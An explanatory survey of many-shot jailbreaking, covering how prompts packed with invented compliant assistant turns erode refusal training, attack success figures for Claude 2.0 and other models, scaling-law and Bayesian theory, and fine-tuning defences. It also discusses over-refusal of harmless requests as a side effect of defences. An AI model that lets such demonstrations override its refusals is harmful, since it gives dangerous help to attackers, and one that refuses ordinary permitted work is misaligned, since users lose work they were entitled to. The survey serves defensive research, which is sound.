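# Resisting many-shot jailbreaking while preserving benign in-context learning

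## How models learn from many examples, and how this can undo refusal training

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next across an enormous body of writing, and then train it further to behave as an assistant that answers questions. The later stage includes refusal training, in which the model learns to decline dangerous requests, such as those for weapon instructions. Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack that can undo refusal training without altering the model. The attacker fills the prompt, the text that the model receives, with dozens or hundreds of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the model continues the pattern.

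The attack relies on a language model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, which ordinary users want for harmless tasks. Researchers described the attack at scale in 2024 and have since looked for ways to train models to stop learning harmful patterns from their prompts while still learning harmless ones.

### Learning from the prompt

A model's context window holds the text it can take into account when it answers, including the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation and any pasted documents. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words and word fragments. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens, according to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025). At the start of 2023, a window still held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models could take in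 a million or more, according to Anthropic's plain-language account of the attack, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024).

Suppose a bank's staff file customers' messages under numbers they made up, such as 11 for a card that never arrived, 42 for a double charge and 7 for a forgotten password. A model couldn't work out this scheme from general knowledge. But if the prompt lists a few hundred old messages with their numbers and ends with a new message, a capable model can often give the right number. This is in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task or pattern from the prompt alone, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). Without the list in the prompt, the model can no longer apply the scheme. Each message with its number is called a demonstration, or shot.

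Researchers build tests the same way. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) uses three classification datasets whose classes are labeled with numbers, so a model can learn what the numbers mean only from the demonstrations. A model that had stopped learning from its prompt would fail such a test, but it might still do well on one whose labels were ordinary English words, because it could guess the task from the words.

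### What harmless tasks gain from hundreds of demonstrations

Short context windows had room for only a handful of demonstrations, and researchers called this few-shot learning. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues made the first systematic study of hundreds of demonstrations in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). According to *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, 2026), that study found strong gains across many tasks, including translation for languages with little written material, and on some tasks the results were comparable to those of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for the job). Even in 2024, the largest number of demonstrations did not give the best results on some tasks. Bertsch and colleagues (2025), as cited in *AdapShot* (2026), reported that gains continued with more demonstrations, especially when a model has many labels to choose from.

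That pattern has held up for classification. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash with 0 to 200 demonstrations. On a task with 50 types of question, accuracy with randomly chosen demonstrations was still rising between 150 and 200. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used many more demonstrations on a real version of the bank example, in which a model sorts customer requests into 77 classes. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, improved until it had seen about 50 to 70 demonstrations per class (3,850 to 5,390 in total), then levelled off. On translation, a larger Llama model improved only a little, probably because it had learned most of what it needed in training.

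Adding demonstrations has a less regular effect on tasks that call for reasoning. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, used demonstrations that contained full worked solutions. With more demonstrations, models without a separate reasoning phase often got worse at mathematics, while models that reason before answering mostly improved. Between 16 and 128 demonstrations, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B went from 66% to 73% on geometry problems. OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.2 stayed at 76% on geometry and rose from 81% to 86% on questions about detective stories. To check what the models were learning from the demonstrations, Chung and colleagues kept every geometry question and final answer but pasted the same worked solution under all of them. This barely changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy with 16 demonstrations but lowered it by two and a half points with 128. The gap is modest, but it suggests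 that the model was learning how to solve the problems and not just getting used to the format.

Adding more examples can also make a model perform worse. Salim and colleagues filled context windows of up to a million tokens with material in Javanese and Sundanese, and two small models stopped improving between 16,000 and 65,000 tokens. Near the limit of the window, their translations got worse, sometimes falling below the level they had reached with no demonstrations. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) describes a similar decline on reasoning problems and attributes it partly to the length of the context itself. The choice of benign task therefore matters a good deal when testing a defence against many-shot jailbreaking. If demonstrations never helped GPT-5.2 with geometry, an unchanged geometry score after new training doesn't show that its in-context learning survived.

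### The attack and its results in 2024

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues used the same ability for harm. Their prompts contained an invented conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, followed by the question the attacker wants answered. The experiments, most of them on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, covered three kinds of bad behaviour. The first set of questions consisted of requests for help with things that providers' usage policies forbid, and the second of yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits. The questions in the third set were innocent, but the assistant in the invented conversation replied with insults.

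Anil and colleagues sum up the result by saying that the attack did not work at all with 5 demonstrations and worked consistently with 256. Their detailed figures are more uneven. For requests that break usage policies, the percentage of harmful answers from Claude 2.0 rose like this:

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
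| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 32 | 4 | 18 | 8 | 12 |
| 64 | 14 | 37 | 33 | 31 |
| 128 | 29 | 51 | 64 | 40 |
| 205 | 39 | 73 | 68 | 57 |

Claude 2.0 complied most consistently with requests for insults, giving them more than half the time after about 8 demonstrations and more than 90% of the time after 256. It still refused most violent or hateful requests after 205 demonstrations. In all these categories, though, it complied more often as demonstrations were added, and Anil and colleagues saw no levelling off when they lengthened the prompts to nearly 70,000 tokens.

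Other companies' models were also vulnerable. On questions about psychopathic traits, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all gave harmful answers nearly 100% of the time with around 128 demonstrations. Answering "yes" to a personality question endangers nobody, so this result is better evidence of how readily models copy a pattern than of what an attacker could extract from them.

Anil and colleagues tested how broadly a model generalizes from such a prompt by taking the final question from one category and the demonstrations from others. When every demonstration concerned discrimination, the model did not help with deception. When the demonstrations came from every category except deception, it helped with deception about as often as when they were about deception. The other categories mostly showed a weaker version of the same effect. A natural reading is that the model learns from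 varied demonstrations that the assistant complies with any request, but learns from narrow ones only how to handle one topic.

Anil and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that larger models needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given chance of a harmful answer. Anthropic considered this troubling because larger models also have the most potential for harm.

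All these models are now several generations old, and refusal training has improved. *JailMeter* (2026) re-ran 11 kinds of jailbreak on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates fell, on the whole, from older models to newer ones. That comparison pools many techniques, so it gives only indirect evidence about many-shot jailbreaking. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) tests many-shot attacks specifically, but its models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025 or before, and its prompts averaged between roughly 1,600 and 5,300 tokens. Its results therefore don't show how a current model would respond to a prompt that fills a million-token window.

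### The power law

Counting harmful answers is a crude way to track how a model changes as a prompt grows. The first row of the table shows almost none, although the model may already be shifting. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured negative log-likelihood (NLL), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model would produce a given harmful answer word for word. A probability of one half gives an NLL of 0.7 and a probability of one in a thousand gives 6.9, so a lower NLL means a more probable answer. NLL does not convert directly into an attack success rate, because a model that is unlikely to produce one wording may still comply in another.

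Averaged over many questions, the NLL of harmful answers followed a power law:

NLL = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of demonstrations, C sets the height at which the curve starts, α sets how fast it falls, and K is a floor that the curve approaches but never passes. When K is zero, taking logarithms turns the formula into log NLL = log C − α·log n, which is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. C sets the line's intercept, and the exponent α sets its slope.

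Suppose K = 0 and α = 0.5, and an attacker wants to lower the NLL of an answer to 1, which is a probability of about 37%. If C is 10, this takes 100 demonstrations, because 10/√100 = 1. If refusal training doubles C to 20, it takes 400. Doubling C quadruples the number of demonstrations needed for any target NLL, because the formula rearranges to n = (C/NLL)^(1/α).

With a single demonstration, the same doubling cuts the probability of the harmful answer from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 485 million. But an attacker only has to write a prompt four times as long to offset the doubling, so a developer who tested only short prompts would wrongly think the problem was solved.

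Lowering α, by contrast, weakens the effect of adding demonstrations. If C stays at 10 and α falls from 0.5 to 0.01, a thousand demonstrations reduce the NLL only from 10 to 9.3. At α = 0, adding demonstrations has no effect. Raising K would also help, since with K = 5 the probability of the answer cannot exceed 0.7% at any prompt length. Anil and colleagues concluded that an effective solution has to reduce the slope or raise K on harmful tasks, but their own fine-tuning mainly moved the intercept.

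A higher intercept still helps as long as context windows are limited, and it helps more when α is smaller. If α were 0.25, doubling C would multiply the required demonstrations by 16. But context windows have grown from 4,000 tokens to a million, a factor of 250, which at α = 0.5 is about enough to cancel a sixteenfold increase in C.

The power law is an empirical fit, and other formulas fit the measurements about as well. Anil and colleagues found that a variant with one more parameter fitted better with few demonstrations, where the plain power law is least accurate. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derived an alternative law from probability theory that matched the existing ones in accuracy. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated the downward trend, reporting a power law for harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

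The data also show the distinction between slope and intercept. When Anil and colleagues changed the labels that mark who is speaking in the invented conversation, the curve moved up or down but its slope hardly changed. Larger models had steeper curves on many tasks, meaning that they learned faster in context. Exceptions included TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On both, the best fit for an older family of Anthropic models used the same exponent for every model size and let only the height of the curve vary.

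### Why the same curve appears on harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues then ran the measurement on six question sets unrelated to harm: LogiQA (logical reasoning), TriviaQA (general knowledge), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA, and CREAK (judging claims about people and things). On each set, the NLL of the target answer fell as a power law with the number of demonstrations.

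From this they inferred that if the circuits (the internal machinery) behind many-shot jailbreaking also carry out in-context learning in general, then protecting a model from the attack without harming its general ability "may prove challenging". Different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape, so studies of model internals are needed to determine whether the circuits are in fact shared.

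The toy model in the paper's appendix shows that the power-law shape reveals little about the mechanism behind it. In the model, a single attention head, a component that moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, averages a signal from each of the n demonstrations. The average typically differs from its long-run value by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Errors in either direction are equally likely, so to a first approximation they cancel, and what remains shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The chance of a harmful answer therefore approaches its final level along a power law with exponent −1. This argument doesn't depend on what the demonstrations are about, so a model with separate averaging mechanisms for harmful and harmless patterns would produce a power law for both.

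The comparison is also limited because the benign and harmful curves come from different models. Anil and colleagues measured the benign curves on the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, before any refusal training, whereas the harmful curves come from finished assistants. The benign results therefore show that in-context learning follows a power law in general, but they do not compare the two kinds of learning in one model.

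### The conflict, and what a defence might damage

Developers want the same set of weights to keep α close to zero when the demonstrations show harmful compliance and to leave it unchanged for everything else. A model that ignores its prompt would also have a flat harmful curve, so a flat curve is weak evidence of success unless developers also measure the harmless curves.

An alternative to retraining is to limit the length of the context window. Anthropic noted that this is the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but it wanted a solution that let users keep the benefit of long inputs. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with windows of 200,000 and one million tokens on 42 long tasks. The million-token version led at every checkpoint over twelve hours, by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 at the end, even though both versions could keep notes in files outside the window.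 Limiting the number of demonstrations enough to block the attack would also restrict useful learning. The small Llama model in the banking test was still improving at several thousand demonstrations, more than ten times the 256 that were enough to jailbreak Claude 2.0.

Training leaves the context window unchanged but may harm the model in other ways. The most obvious risk is that the model gets worse at learning new tasks for which the prompt is the only source of information, such as using the bank's private codes. This loss is fairly easy to detect if the test uses labels that the model cannot guess.

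A defence might also make a model worse at adopting a style or persona from examples. A novelist may paste in forty pages of a character's dialogue and ask for the next scene, and a company may supply old replies to customers so that new ones sound alike. Many-shot jailbreaking has a similar form, because its demonstrations show an assistant with a certain character, which the model then adopts. A model that had learned to keep its own voice whatever the prompt contained would resist the attack but write the novelist's scene in the wrong voice, and tests of classification accuracy would not detect this problem.

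Users also often give examples to change an assistant's default habits, such as writing long answers, adding caveats or using a particular spelling. After fifty questions with one-word answers, for instance, a model will answer in one word. Refusal is a similar default, which the model follows unless the context changes its behavior. Training a model to keep refusing despite contrary examples could therefore make its other defaults harder to change too. The model might then still learn new tasks from examples but keep answering in its default style.

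Finally, a model might refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. An attack and a completed exam can both look like a long run of questions and answers. A model trained to treat this format as suspicious could decline to mark a nursing student's answers about drug doses, even if it could still learn from the prompt as well as before.

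## What theory says about separating harmful from benign learning

If harmful and benign in-context learning can be separated, a defence against many-shot jailbreaking need not damage the benign kind. Theorists have mostly studied this using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. They can say fairly precisely what would have to change inside a model to stop many-shot jailbreaking, but much less about how far that change would harm benign learning.

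### Demonstrations as evidence

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) treats a trained assistant as a mixture of two modes, a safe one that refuses harmful requests and a harmful one that complies. Refusal training makes the harmful mode very improbable at the start of a conversation. A demonstration of harmful compliance counts as evidence for the harmful mode, because that mode is more likely to produce such text. The paper is about models that take images as well as text, but its equations also cover text alone.

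The odds of the harmful mode are its probability divided by the probability of the safe mode. Bayes' theorem multiplies these odds, at each demonstration, by the ratio of the probabilities that the two modes give to that demonstration. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log-odds of the harmful mode = log prior odds + n·w

Here n is the number of demonstrations, and w is the average evidence in each one, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms).

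Suppose the prior odds of the harmful mode are one in a million, or −13.8 in natural logarithms, and each demonstration adds 0.1 nats of evidence for it. This evidence is weak, since the harmful mode gives each demonstration only about 10% more probability than the safe mode does. The log-odds still reach zero, which is even odds, after about 138 demonstrations. The probability of the harmful mode rises suddenly, from about 1 in 6,700 after 50 demonstrations to 1% after 92 and 99% after 184.

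| Prior odds | Evidence per demonstration (nats) | Demonstrations needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 138 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 161 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.1 | 276 |
| 1 in a million | 0.05 | 276 |
| 1 in a million | 0 | never reached |

If the prior is made ten times lower, an attacker needs only 23 more demonstrations. Halving the evidence from each demonstration doubles the number needed. To get the same protection from the prior alone, a developer would have to lower it from one in a million to one in a trillion. The prior corresponds roughly to the intercept of the power-law curves, and the evidence per demonstration to their slope. However, lowering the prior adds to the number of demonstrations needed, whereas raising the intercept multiplies it.

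A model in the harmful mode may not always comply with a harmful request, and one in the safe mode may occasionally comply. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute the chance of a harmful answer by averaging each mode's rate of harmful answers, weighted by the probability of that mode. Demonstrations of refusal count as evidence for the safe mode and subtract from the total evidence for the harmful mode. Zhang and colleagues base their proposed defence on this effect.

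Zhang and colleagues tested whether two modes are the right number by recording the internal activations of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B under different sets of demonstrations and fitting them with one to four clusters. They scored each fit with a standard criterion that penalises extra clusters, where lower is better. Two clusters scored 96,813, compared with 100,323 for three and 100,988 for one. This is decent evidence that the activations fall into two groups, but weaker evidence for Bayesian updating, because two clusters could also appear if the model's activations simply differ between refusals and compliant answers.

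### Evidence that shrinks as the prompt grows

The formula gives the five-hundredth demonstration as much weight as the first. Measured curves rise more slowly than that, so Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, discount the evidence as it piles up:

log-odds = b + g·n^(1−d)

Here b is the log prior odds, g sets the scale of the evidence, and d, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later demonstrations lose weight. (The paper writes d as α, but this α is not the slope of the NLL curve.) When d is zero, the formula reduces to the simple sum. Bigelow and colleagues added the discount because earlier researchers had measured power laws, not because it follows from Bayes' theorem. With the discount, the formula closely matched small models' answers to questions about personality.

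If d = 0.5 and g = 1, the first demonstration adds one nat of evidence and the hundredth adds about 0.05. Overcoming prior odds of one in a million now takes 191 demonstrations. Making the prior odds ten times lower adds 69 demonstrations, and halving g instead quadruples the original number to about 763. Both kinds of training raise the number of demonstrations needed by more than they did under the simple sum. Neither makes the model safe at every length, because the total evidence grows in proportion to n^(1−d), which has no limit when d is below 1.

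### A scaling law derived from Bayes' theorem

The formulas so far give the probability of a mode, while experimenters usually measure the probability of a particular answer. Arora and colleagues derived a curve for the answer. They start with a model that has learned several tasks, each with a prior probability ρ, and each giving some probability P to the example in the prompt. They assume that the examples are independent once the task is fixed and that all of them are equally informative. After n examples, a task's weight is its prior multiplied by P once for each example, or ρ·Pⁿ. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probability that the model assigns to each task, and averaging P over the tasks with those probabilities gives the chance of the next answer. With the demonstrated task marked + and everything else marked −, the result is:

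p(n) = [ρ₊·P₊^(En+1) + ρ₋·P₋^(En+1)] / [ρ₊·P₊^(En) + ρ₋·P₋^(En)]

- ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior probabilities of the demonstrated task and of the alternative.
- P₊ is the probability of the demonstrated answer if the model were certain that it should perform the demonstrated task.
- P₋ is the probability of the same answer under the alternative.
- E is an efficiency coefficient (K in the original), which allows a demonstration to count for more or less than one full update.

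Taking the ratio of the two weights recovers the log-odds model. The log prior odds are log(ρ₊/ρ₋), and the evidence per demonstration is w = E·log(P₊/P₋). If E is 1, P₊ is 0.50 and P₋ is 0.45, each demonstration provides 0.105 nats of evidence, close to the figure in the worked example.

Written this way, the law includes a third quantity that training might change, P₊. As n grows, p(n) approaches P₊, so the NLL of the answer approaches a floor of −log P₊, which appears in the power law as K. A model that had lost the knowledge needed to answer a dangerous question would have a low P₊, and more demonstrations would not bring the knowledge back.

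### Whether models really update this way

The fit of the curves can't establish that models are Bayesian. Arora and colleagues compared four formulas on seven Llama and Gemma models. As a share of the average probability being predicted, the typical error was 16.0% for the logistic curve, which has no Bayesian derivation, 16.3% for the Bayesian law, 16.4% for a power law with an extra parameter and 16.8% for the plain power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian law did better at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but that was in toy models. Arora and colleagues conclude that models' behavior is compatible with a Bayesian reading, but they don't claim to have proved that reading.

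*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) argues that it is not. Its test relies on the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. For example, a model sees 50 flips of a biased coin and forecasts the next one. It then makes up another 25 flips and forecasts again, and the process is repeated many times. The invented flips contain no new information about the coin, so the forecast should stay the same on average, and a drift means the model has learned something from flips it made up.

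Falck and colleagues found that with 25 invented coin flips, most of the models they tested stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner. GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100 invented flips, more models fell outside that range. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a made-up medical task written in ordinary language.

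Falck and colleagues give more weight to failures in short runs of model-generated data because long runs are a harsh test. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step will make at least one error in 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs. The study also deliberately uses small artificial datasets, and all its models date from 2023 or earlier.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, supplied all the flips and reached a conclusion more favourable to the Bayesian account. The small open models they tested began with a bias towards heads. Describing the coin's bias in words had little effect unless the model had been trained to follow instructions, but showing a model flips changed its forecasts. In one experiment, the coin came up heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. The forecasts followed Bayes' theorem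 fairly well once Gupta and colleagues gave older flips less weight in the calculation, and in some cases the match was almost perfect.

This experiment is closer to many-shot jailbreaking than one in which the model invents its own data, because an attacker also supplies the evidence. The fading could considerably help or hurt the attacker. In the rule that Gupta and colleagues fitted, the prior fades along with the older flips. If the same happens in the worked example, with the running log-odds shrinking by 1% before each demonstration adds 0.1 nats, the odds become even after about 86 demonstrations instead of 138. But if the demonstrations fade and the prior doesn't, their total can never exceed 10 nats, and the probability of the harmful mode never rises above about 2%, however long the prompt. Whether forgetting protects a model therefore depends on whether the effect of its refusal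 training also fades, which a coin-flip experiment can't show.

### What a theorem about long prompts rules out

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a result that people sometimes take to mean that no training can withstand a long enough prompt. Its assumptions are narrower than that. The theorem gives every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour, and it treats the model's text as a mixture of two components:

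p·(ill-behaved component) + (1 − p)·(well-behaved component)

The weight p must be greater than zero, and the ill-behaved component's average score must be at most some negative number γ after any prompt. The two components must also stay distinguishable. Each new sentence from the ill-behaved component must provide, on average, more than β nats of evidence that it came from that component rather than the other, however many sentences came before it.

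Given all this, for any small number ε there is a prompt that brings the average score of the whole model below γ + ε. The prompt needs this many sentences:

(log(1/p) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

The proof builds the prompt from sentences drawn from the ill-behaved component. Each sentence favours that component by more than β nats on average, so some sequence of k sentences must favour it by more than k·β nats in total. Once the total is large enough to overcome the component's small starting weight, the mixture behaves almost exactly like that component. This is the same log-odds model, but the target is near certainty instead of even odds. With p at one in a million and both β and ε at 0.1, the formula gives 175 sentences.

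Wolf and colleagues extended the result to two common safeguards, which lengthen the attack prompt that the theorem guarantees but don't remove it. If a developer puts a fixed safety text at the start of every conversation, the prompt grows in proportion to the length of that text. If the developer samples N answers and releases only the best, the prompt grows by (log N)/β, which is 46 sentences for a hundred samples in the example.

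They also estimated β from real models. Nobody can extract the components of a trained model, so they used Llama 2 13B's chat version and a copy fine-tuned to express disagreeable attitudes as stand-ins. The two differed by about 20 nats per sentence, and the chat model became disagreeable after roughly three sentences. These numbers can't hold for dangerous requests. At 20 nats per demonstration, a single demonstration would overcome a prior of one in a million, but Claude 2.0 still refused most violent or hateful requests after 205 demonstrations.

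The gap was about five times larger for the chat model than for the version without safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training lowers the prior of bad behaviour but also makes that behaviour more distinguishable. The second effect would undo much of the benefit of the first, since a fivefold rise in β cancels a fall in the prior from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion. Training could make bad behaviour more distinguishable because, in the log-odds formula, w depends on how improbable a demonstration is under the safe mode. If training makes compliance extremely improbable under the safe mode, a transcript full of compliance becomes very strong evidence that the model is not in that mode.

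So the theorem shows that a developer cannot make a model safe at every prompt length just by making a persistent bad component rare and leaving it otherwise intact. Several other approaches remain possible.

One option is to limit the prompt's length. A model with a short enough context window cannot receive the prompt that the theorem guarantees exists, though a shorter prompt might also work, since the formula gives only an upper bound on the length needed. Today's million-token windows hold about 10,000 demonstrations of 100 tokens each. If each demonstration adds 0.1 nats of evidence for the harmful mode, the prior odds of that mode would have to be below 1 in 10^434 for the safe mode to remain more probable.

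The theorem also does not apply when the prior is exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues assume that alignment never reduces it to zero, and language models do give every string of words at least some tiny probability. But a model can have a tiny chance of giving a bad answer without having a bad component with positive weight. A model that complies with harmful requests once in a million times, at random and regardless of what came before, has a 1 in 10^6000 chance of complying a thousand times in a row. If it contained a component that always complied, with a weight of one in a million, that chance would be at least one in a million. The random model therefore has no such component, and no prompt makes it more likely to comply. The theorem does not apply to it because the theorem covers failures that persist once they begin.

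Finally, demonstrations might carry no evidence, or their total evidence might have a ceiling below what is needed to overcome the prior. Evidence that shrinks with each sentence does not guarantee such a ceiling. Wolf and colleagues show that their result still holds if the evidence per sentence falls in proportion to 1/n^η, with η below 1, because the sum still grows without limit. The discounted evidence in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues has the same form, so their discount doesn't protect a model either.

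The dispute over whether models are Bayesian hardly affects this theorem. A language model builds text one token at a time, so the probability of a continuation is, by definition, the probability of the whole text divided by the probability of the prompt. The proof requires no other assumption about how the model learns. The failures that Falck and colleagues found are a problem for the scaling law and for a constant w, because both assume that the order of the examples doesn't matter. The open question for the theorem is whether real models contain a component that misbehaves persistently.

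### Why separation is possible in principle

These results do not cover benign learning specifically. The score in the theorem could instead measure whether a model writes in French, and the theorem would then guarantee that a long enough prompt makes it do so. Each behaviour has its own prior and its own evidence per demonstration, and the equations do not require the evidence for harmful compliance to rise and fall with the evidence for a benign task such as using a bank's filing codes.

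Resisting many-shot jailbreaking doesn't logically require worse benign in-context learning, because a policy can do the first without the second. One such policy refuses if the final request is harmful and otherwise answers exactly as the original model would have after the same prompt. On harmless requests, it learns codes, styles and formats from demonstrations as well as the original did, because its answers are the same. On harmful requests, it refuses no matter how many demonstrations the prompt contains. The theorem doesn't apply to this policy, since no part of it complies with harmful requests.

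A model can follow this policy and still reason in a Bayesian way. On the open web, the earlier part of a document is good evidence about the later part, because the same people usually wrote both. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker wrote the whole invented conversation. An attacker could write it just as easily for a safe assistant as for a harmful one, so it is equally probable in either case, and a reasoner who knew where the text came from would set w to zero. The same reasoner could still learn from the demonstrations what the user wants. That determines the right answer for the bank's clerk but not for the attacker, because an assistant can understand that someone wants help with a crime and still decline.

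### Where the difficulty goes

The policy depends on whether a request is harmful, and most of the difficulty is in recognising that. Zhang and colleagues use a separate detector to do this in their own defence, whereas a model trained to follow the policy would have to do it internally.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, and that the model recognises 98% of harmful requests while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would stop 98 harmful ones and refuse 9,999 harmless ones, or about a hundred harmless refusals for each harmful request stopped. The 2% of harmful requests it misses would remain fully vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking, because the policy would still learn from the prompt as usual. These figures assume that the prompt doesn't affect recognition. If a few hundred demonstrations that treat dangerous questions as routine also lower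 the model's estimate of how dangerous the final question is, the model will miss a larger share of harmful requests as the attack gets longer.

A developer could prevent this by having the model judge the final request as though the demonstrations were absent. This loses nothing in clear cases, since a request for help with a bombing is harmful whatever precedes it. But in borderline cases, the earlier text can affect the right answer. For example, a question about the fatal dose of a common painkiller might follow two hundred answered calls from a poison centre. If the log is real, it is a good reason to answer, but an attacker could have made it up. An honest user and an attacker can send identical prompts, and any policy that sees only the prompt must treat them alike. On such prompts, resisting attacks conflicts with serving honest users, and better training can't remove the conflict.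 How much this matters depends on how common these prompts are, which the theory doesn't establish.

Training adds a further problem because developers adjust a model's weights until its answers match a set of examples, and many different policies can match the same examples. If every long prompt in the training set contains harmful demonstrations and ends in a refusal, a model can score perfectly by recognising harm, but also by refusing after any long run of questions and answers or by giving less weight to its prompt in general. Adding long harmless prompts with ordinary answers would rule out the crudest of these shortcuts, but only for prompts that resemble the added ones.

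The terms of the scaling law help distinguish some of these outcomes. Training might lower only ρ₊, the prior of harmful compliance, which would leave benign learning intact, but a longer prompt would still overcome it. It might bring P₊ and P₋ closer together for harmful answers alone, which is what a developer would want. Or it might lower E, the efficiency coefficient. Arora and colleagues fit a single E to all the tasks they model together, so lowering it slows harmful and harmless learning in the same proportion. Halving E would double both the length of the attack and the number of old messages that the bank's staff have to paste in before the model learns their codes.

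## Experiments on small models: what fine-tuning changes

Fitting the scaling law before and after fine-tuning could show which of its terms changed. But nobody knows the true values of those terms in a commercial model, so researchers can't check a fitted curve against them. Arora and colleagues therefore built small models whose five tasks and priors they knew in advance. They fine-tuned the models to suppress four of the tasks, then tried to bring those four back with demonstrations.

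### Five artificial languages

The training text came from five hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model produces text by moving at random between states that a reader can't see, each with its own fixed probabilities for emitting symbols. The five models used the same 50 symbols but arranged them differently, so they are like five artificial languages. Each document came from one language, chosen with equal probability.

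Arora and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on this text from scratch. The models had between 1 and 16 layers and between 8 million and 114 million weights, and training used about the same amount of computation for each size. A test prompt contained a series of short samples, all in the same language. After each sample, they recorded the probability the model gave to the correct last symbol of the next one. This probability rises as the model infers the language from the samples. Models with one or two layers didn't learn from the prompt, but all the larger ones did.

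When they fitted the Bayesian law to these curves, the five priors came out roughly equal, as expected, and longer samples gave a higher efficiency coefficient E. So before any fine-tuning, the terms of the law corresponded to features of the training data.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Arora and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on one favoured language, with the other four standing in for unwanted behaviour. Fine-tuning could lower a suppressed language's prior, which a longer prompt can overcome, or it could lower P₊, the level that the language's curve approaches, which a longer prompt can't raise.

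The prior shifted abruptly to the favoured language once fine-tuning passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models. With enough fine-tuning, P₊ also fell for the four suppressed languages, and the amount needed was about the same for models of every size. The models had become worse at predicting those languages even when the prompt made it obvious which language it was in.

Reaching that stage could take a lot of training. The longest fine-tuning runs used as much data as five passes through the pretraining text, which was all the pretraining the 16-layer model had received. Arora and colleagues suggest that developers of real models may do too little instruction tuning, relative to pretraining, to change the models' knowledge. The law also fitted heavily fine-tuned models less well, with a typical error of about 11%, up from 3% before fine-tuning, so its terms are least reliable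 where they indicate lost knowledge.

The effect of model size depends on how researchers set up the comparison. When Arora and colleagues gave every model the same number of passes through the data instead of the same amount of computation, the small models had not finished learning before fine-tuning began. P₊ then fell much faster in small models than in large ones, which made fine-tuning look more superficial in large models than it was. Because undertraining can create a false trend between 22 million and 114 million weights, it is risky to extend any trend from these models to ones thousands of times larger.

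The fine-tuning text was entirely in the favoured language, so the models were never trained to return to it after a prompt full of another language. The experiment therefore resembles ordinary refusal training, and its results may not hold for fine-tuning directly on attacks.

### Preference training also lowered the favoured behaviour

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It rewards the model for increasing this margin, in which "before" refers to the model at the start of DPO:

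margin = log(preferred now / preferred before) − log(rejected now / rejected before)

Suppose both answers start with a probability of 40%. If the preferred answer falls to 20% and the rejected one to 0.4%, the margin rises from 0 to 3.9. The DPO loss therefore falls, although the model has become half as likely to give the preferred answer.

For DPO, Arora and colleagues used text in the favoured language as the preferred answer and text in one of the other four as the rejected answer. DPO lowered P₊ for all five languages, including the favoured one, using at most a tenth as much data as the longest supervised runs. In small models that had not finished pretraining, the favoured language collapsed completely.

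Larger models can fail in the same way. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" became more likely. They also used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. The probability of the preferred answer tended to fall most when the model represented the two answers similarly. Removing such pairs from the training data prevented the loss of refusals, and worked better than adding a supervised term that directly rewards the preferred answer.

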